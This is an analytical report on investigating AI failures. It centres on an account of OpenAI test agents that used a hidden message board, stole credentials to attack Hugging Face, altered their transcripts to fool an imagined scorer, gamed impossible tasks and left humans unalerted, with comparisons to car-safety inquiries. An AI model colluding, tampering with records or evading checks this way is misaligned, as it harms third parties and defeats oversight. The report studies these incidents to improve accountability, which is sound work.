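In most cases, the provider can copy the system before changing it, so that engineers can repair the system in use and experiment on the copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which is cheap to keep. The copy should also include the system prompt, the scaffolding, the retrieved documents, the tool settings and the version of the serving software. Engineers can't copy some conditions, such as other people's web pages or the load on the servers at the time, so they still need logs of what the system received.

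Another way is to stop using the system where it fails and leave the software unchanged for now. Waymo issued a recall in 2026 because its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA reported that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while the remedy was still being developed. Austin ISD had similarly asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running. Such restrictions protect people without depending on a correct diagnosis of the fault, but they also take the service away from its users, which matters more for a hospital's diagnostic system than for a taxi.

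Preserved evidence is useful only if investigators see it. Cruise had video of the whole collision, but its first report to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Anyone who relied on that report would have investigated why the car hit her but not why it moved again.

### Does a repair need a diagnosis?

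Developers often stop a failure without knowing its cause, and sometimes that is enough. Tesla's "actually smart summon" feature lets owners move their cars around a car park by phone, and some of the cars hit gates, garage doors and parked vehicles. Tesla released a series of updates, and NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the incidents were rare and mostly at low speed, with no reported injuries, although the agency stressed that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. Three months later, NHTSA also closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), which does not explain why the cars braked.

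In their 2026 position paper, Chang and colleagues object to making such repairs the main way of maintaining a system. They accept that developers must patch urgent failures quickly, and that patching is enough if the possible failures are few or have little in common. Otherwise, they want developers to correct whole groups of related failures, partly because rare failures take a long time to find. In their mathematical model, a developer can correct a situation only after a user runs into it. If there are 1,000 failing situations and the developer corrects them one by one, the last ten take about 39% of the rounds of repair. If the situations fall into 50 equal groups, correcting whole groups takes fewer rounds even when each attempt is only 3% as likely to succeed as a single repair.

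Their main example, the incidents with a fire engine and a school bus, is weaker than their mathematics. The article they cite for the school bus is about a Tesla that knocked down child-sized dummies, not children. The titles of their two sources also suggest different products, Autopilot in 2023 and Full Self-Driving in 2025, which NHTSA treats separately in its letter to Tesla. They infer from a lack of later reports that Tesla had repaired the fire engine problem, without knowing how often its cars encountered parked fire engines. By the rule of three, 30 such encounters without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

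In August 2026, Anthropic reported a result that appears to favour the opposite view. Automated researchers, which are AI agents that carry out research tasks, had mitigated all ten of the failures they were asked to work on. With only ten cases, the true success rate could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence), and this estimate applies only to failures like those ten. Still, if agents can reliably reduce a failure once somebody has pointed it out, patching would take much less human work, which would weaken one part of Chang and colleagues' case, that people have to do most of the work in each round of repair.

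It wouldn't affect the part about discovery, because somebody had already chosen the ten target failures, whereas in the model most of the time is spent waiting for rare failures to appear. Waiting may be acceptable for a chatbot with an irritating habit, but for a car that passes school buses, each failure found this way puts children at risk. Mitigation also only makes a failure rarer or less severe, which a developer can do without correcting the cause, as with Google Photos.

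The experiments with *AIR* support the case for patching without a full diagnosis. After an incident, the agent writes a rule to block similar actions in future. In tests with three kinds of agent, Xiao and colleagues report that more than 95% of attempts to prevent a recurrence succeeded. In the example of the sensitive file, the rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. Nobody had to work out why the model copied the file. But the rule would also block harmless copies, and it might not stop the agent from leaking the same file by email. The system also detects only incidents that someone has described in advance.

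To write a better rule, the agent would need to know what the leak by copying and a possible leak by email have in common. That knowledge is a partial diagnosis, which has to predict where else the failure will occur but need not explain how the weights produced the behaviour. Chang and colleagues' proposal depends on the same knowledge.

Failures can be grouped by cause or by situation, as the Waymo case shows. Waymo identified a cause, the conflict between two features, and corrected it for every school bus. That correction couldn't help when a car drove on because a remote agent had given it a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues would group failures by situation, and so test whether a car stays still for a school bus, whatever might lead it to move. A test that included remote staff, some of them giving wrong answers, could have exposed the weakness behind the January incident on East Oltorf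 Street before it happened. If a car failed, engineers would still need a diagnosis to know whether to change the driving software, the question it sends to remote staff or the training those staff receive.

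## What independent investigators could and could not establish

Developers usually investigate their own incidents, so outsiders have to take most diagnoses on trust. One exception was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records while its own investigation was under way.

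In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. It proves success by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they all installed software through the same internal server. On 8 July, some of them found that they could leave messages there for each other. About 1,200 agents used the server this way, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on the company's servers and copied private data. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

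### Six days at OpenAI

The outside researchers were two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 transcripts (records of what each agent did, with its raw reasoning) and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

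About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. They value that use at about $400,000.

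Their agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the design of ExploitGym contributed

OpenAI added the last question and set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its response to the incident.

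OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so they paraphrased others. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. They stand by their findings but say these concerns affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. Readers can't tell which passages were affected.

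### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The attack would have looked like data theft to someone at Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials to reach private datasets, including one from a cybersecurity benchmark similar to ExploitGym. Since they were taking a test, the obvious explanation is that they wanted the answers. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August likewise describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

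Wijk and colleagues published their report on the same day, without having seen OpenAI's, and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified vulnerability. They hoped that records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face would show them how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

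The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
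| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Most agents therefore seem to have had both motives, and the two reports differ less than their summaries suggest. The labels are also uncertain, because the investigators had no time to check them carefully and an agent looking for records of other runs may have wanted them to learn about the scorer.

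The order of events is better evidence. The agents could generate flags more than a day before any of them found working Hugging Face credentials, and many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer would have been of little use to them.

An experiment could test this, as with the models that resisted shutdown. Researchers could give new agents the same tasks and tell half of them that nobody will read their transcripts. If the original agents attacked mainly to learn about the scorer, that half should submit the flags they generate and not attack other companies. Neither report describes such a test, and running it on a different model would be less informative.

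### Broken tasks and a check that did not exist

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had generated on the first night.

This false belief would be almost impossible to discover from the attack alone. Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents took, but not that they were trying to get past a check on another company's computers. OpenAI's scoring software wouldn't have helped either, because it didn't contain the check. The connection between the attack and the check appears only in the agents' messages and reasoning. A model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced it, but here the same belief appeared in many transcripts and in what the agents did. For example, they tried to alter their transcripts,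 which would make no sense unless they expected something to read them.

The agents also had a reason to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability, although they had not meant to set impossible tasks. In one task, the program discarded the output the agent needed, so the flag could never reach the agent. That agent started the main message board by posting a request for ideas. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also gives the agents' conclusion that some tasks were impossible as an apparent motive for cheating.

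OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and agents may spend longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. To separate the effects of impossibility and time, OpenAI would have to compare agents that had worked for the same length of time on solvable and impossible tasks.

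OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. This combination may have been less rare than OpenAI says, because agents had been leaving each other notes on the same server since May, and OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models generally tended to improvise message boards.

OpenAI had also seen warning signs. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the server. OpenAI then blocked the weaknesses it had found, switched to a fresh copy of the server, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages. The repair had closed one route, but the tests still included impossible tasks and still used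 a model trained to be persistent.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The agreement did not cover who had seen those signals, what they reported or who decided to restart the tests, so OpenAI's own account is the only one available.

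### How the findings changed between visits

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. If the inquiry had ended then, its conclusions would have been much weaker.

On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

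Before the second visit, the investigators didn't know how much relevant activity was missing from their set of transcripts. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to favour agents that took part in the attack over those whose earlier work led to it. To check, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the test more thoroughly and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

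For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators again traced 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. With one unexplained message in 100, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 4.7%, so "over 95%" would have been safer. But this was a great improvement on 30%, and other investigators could use the same method to estimate how much a company has withheld.

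From the larger set, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word in many of the messages, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They had previously thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They could now also see who had written and read each message, and so how the attack had grown out of the earlier attempts to fool the scorer. They also found that some of the transcripts were false in places, which their first search for deception had missed.

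### Altered transcripts

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to change what it would see. Some made the record show a command or result that differed from the real one. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The true figure is probably higher, since their search missed some cases they already knew about.

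All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and in every case they saw, the agent reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. They found no agent that had managed to erase an earlier entry. But a search like this is most likely to find clumsy alterations. The investigators argue that if agents had made sophisticated changes, there should also have been some of intermediate quality, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable, though they can't rule out exceptions.

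OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the transcripts it gave the investigators, which contained altered results. OpenAI's statement could still be true if the graders and monitors use a record separate from those transcripts, but neither report explains the difference. Investigators of any incident need to know which of a company's records an agent could have changed. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as other critical security software.

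Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the virtual computers the agents worked on sometimes reset. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including on outside services, although the investigators believe this was a small minority of their communication.

### Analysts that were easily persuaded

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens. At an average of two million tokens each, they would take one person reading 250 words a minute about 65 working years to finish. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could.

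These analysts made mistakes that Wijk and colleagues sometimes took a long time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the behaviour's seriousness, because other agents had approved the change.

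GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have caught one. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI may not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a model with published weights on its own computers.

Mechanical tasks were easier to verify. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and the worst was about nine hours. They had no similar set of known answers for checking judgements about motive or deception, where the analysts' errors mattered most.

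The broad findings about the agents' reasoning don't depend on a single summary. Agents in several runs wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. A few missed cases would hardly change these findings.

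### How training contributed

The largest gap in the independent report concerns how the agents came to behave this way. On 28 July, a day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published the questions it thought an outside investigation should answer after such an incident. The agreement left out three of them: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

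OpenAI searched the reasoning in millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the research model. In some cases, training had rewarded it. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high score. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer system also increased during one of the training runs. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but the more serious kinds, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

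OpenAI believes this communication developed from training in which agents collaborated through an official tool. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the unintended message board, so it may have learned that looking for one was useful. Willison had suspected in early August that training was central to the incident. OpenAI's evidence supports his suspicion, although the attack itself took place in an evaluation.

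This evidence is similar to the evidence OpenAI gave for its explanation of the goblins. Counts that rise during training are consistent with rewards causing the behaviour, but a model might also find more ways to cheat as it becomes more capable, whatever it is rewarded for. OpenAI could test its explanation by retraining the model without the rewarded examples, or more cheaply by running ExploitGym on copies saved at different points in training. Its report describes neither experiment, and the outside investigators had no access to the training records or the model.

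After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, first with the plain instructions used in research and then with the system prompt and scaffolding from its products. In preliminary tests, the rate could be more than 100 times lower with the product setup. This shows that the setup matters, but not whether the prompt or the scaffolding caused the drop, because OpenAI changed both together. A rate 100 times lower also doesn't necessarily make an attack unlikely when tens of thousands of agents are running. If the number of attacking agents fell from 700 to seven, one of them might still find working credentials and share them.

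According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI is expanding its use of training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping. This will provide another test of whether impossible tasks were essential to the attack. If they were, the training should greatly reduce similar behaviour. It may do less for an agent that has a solvable task but sees an easier way to get a high score.

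The end of the attack is also partly unexplained. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. They therefore can't say whether the agents would have learned enough to fool the scorer they imagined, or what the agents would have attacked next.

### The inquiry into Uber's test car

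Transport accidents in the United States get a different kind of investigation. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months.

| | Hugging Face attack | Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research | A federal agency |
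| Source of authority | An agreement with OpenAI | The law, including the power to issue subpoenas |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | The probable cause and whatever contributed to it |
| Time from start to report | Four weeks | 20 months |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The NTSB decided, with legal protection for trade secrets |

The NTSB can inspect premises and records without the owner's invitation. It lets companies with relevant expertise take part by supplying facts, but they have no role in its analysis or in deciding the cause. Courts cannot admit NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to be defensive.

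The car had recorded what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted it. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before an emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. A camera inside the car showed that the operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, had repeatedly looked down, and phone records showed that she had been streaming a television programme.

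The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to stop them from becoming inattentive when the automation usually worked. It attributed these failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

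These findings range from a line in the software to the conduct of a state government. Uber could act on most of them without knowing why a neural network had switched between the labels "bicycle" and "vehicle". In the Hugging Face case, comparable findings would explain why staff let the June test continue and who decided it was safe to restart in July.

Legal powers can help investigators find more contributing factors, but they don't determine which one to call the probable cause. The NTSB still had to choose, and it chose the operator, the person nearest to the crash. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not Uber, much as Elish's account of moral crumple zones would predict.

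Powers like the NTSB's would have helped METR and Redwood with scope, time and access to staff, but their evidence would still have been harder to interpret. The NTSB had to explain a few seconds of one car's driving, and the car's logs recorded each classification. METR and Redwood had to explain what more than a thousand agents had done over days of work, and some of those agents had altered their own records.

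### Proposals for wider access

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted AI companies to give a neutral party the kind of access the NTSB has and let it decide what to publish. If companies refused, the commenter wanted the law to require this after incidents above a certain severity.

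The first part of the criticism is mostly fair. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and could remove text. But it also twice invited the investigators back when they said their data were inadequate, which is how they found the altered transcripts. If OpenAI had only wanted a favourable report, it could have stopped after the first visit. The quality of the investigation still depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate, and other companies may be less willing.

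METR's proposal lies between the two arrangements. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to systematically track incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review those investigations, and would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, including escapes from test environments and faked results.

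Being able to run the model is probably the more valuable kind of access. Investigators could then have told the research model that no scorer would read its transcripts, given it only solvable tasks, or removed the message board, and counted the attacks under each condition. Testing copies from earlier in training would have shown when the behaviour appeared. These tests would need isolated computers and close supervision, since the model has already broken out of one test environment.

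With access to the training data, investigators could look for rewarded examples like the copied software library and check OpenAI's counts using their own definitions of cheating. They could not read everything, and the experiments on subliminal learning showed that harmless-looking data can pass a trait to a model. Proving that particular examples caused the behaviour would still require retraining. METR's proposal would let outsiders test many more explanations, but it wouldn't guarantee an answer.

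METR relies on companies' cooperation for its other projects. In October 2026, for example, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. Such work makes METR better at investigating OpenAI, but also gives it more to lose from a dispute with the company. An agency with legal powers would have less reason to worry about the relationship, but it would need people who know as much about these systems as METR does.

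Few inquiries like the Hugging Face one have been made public. METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 includes several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but no investigation of incidents involving Anthropic's models. The list also omits the Hugging Face report, so METR may have published such an investigation elsewhere.
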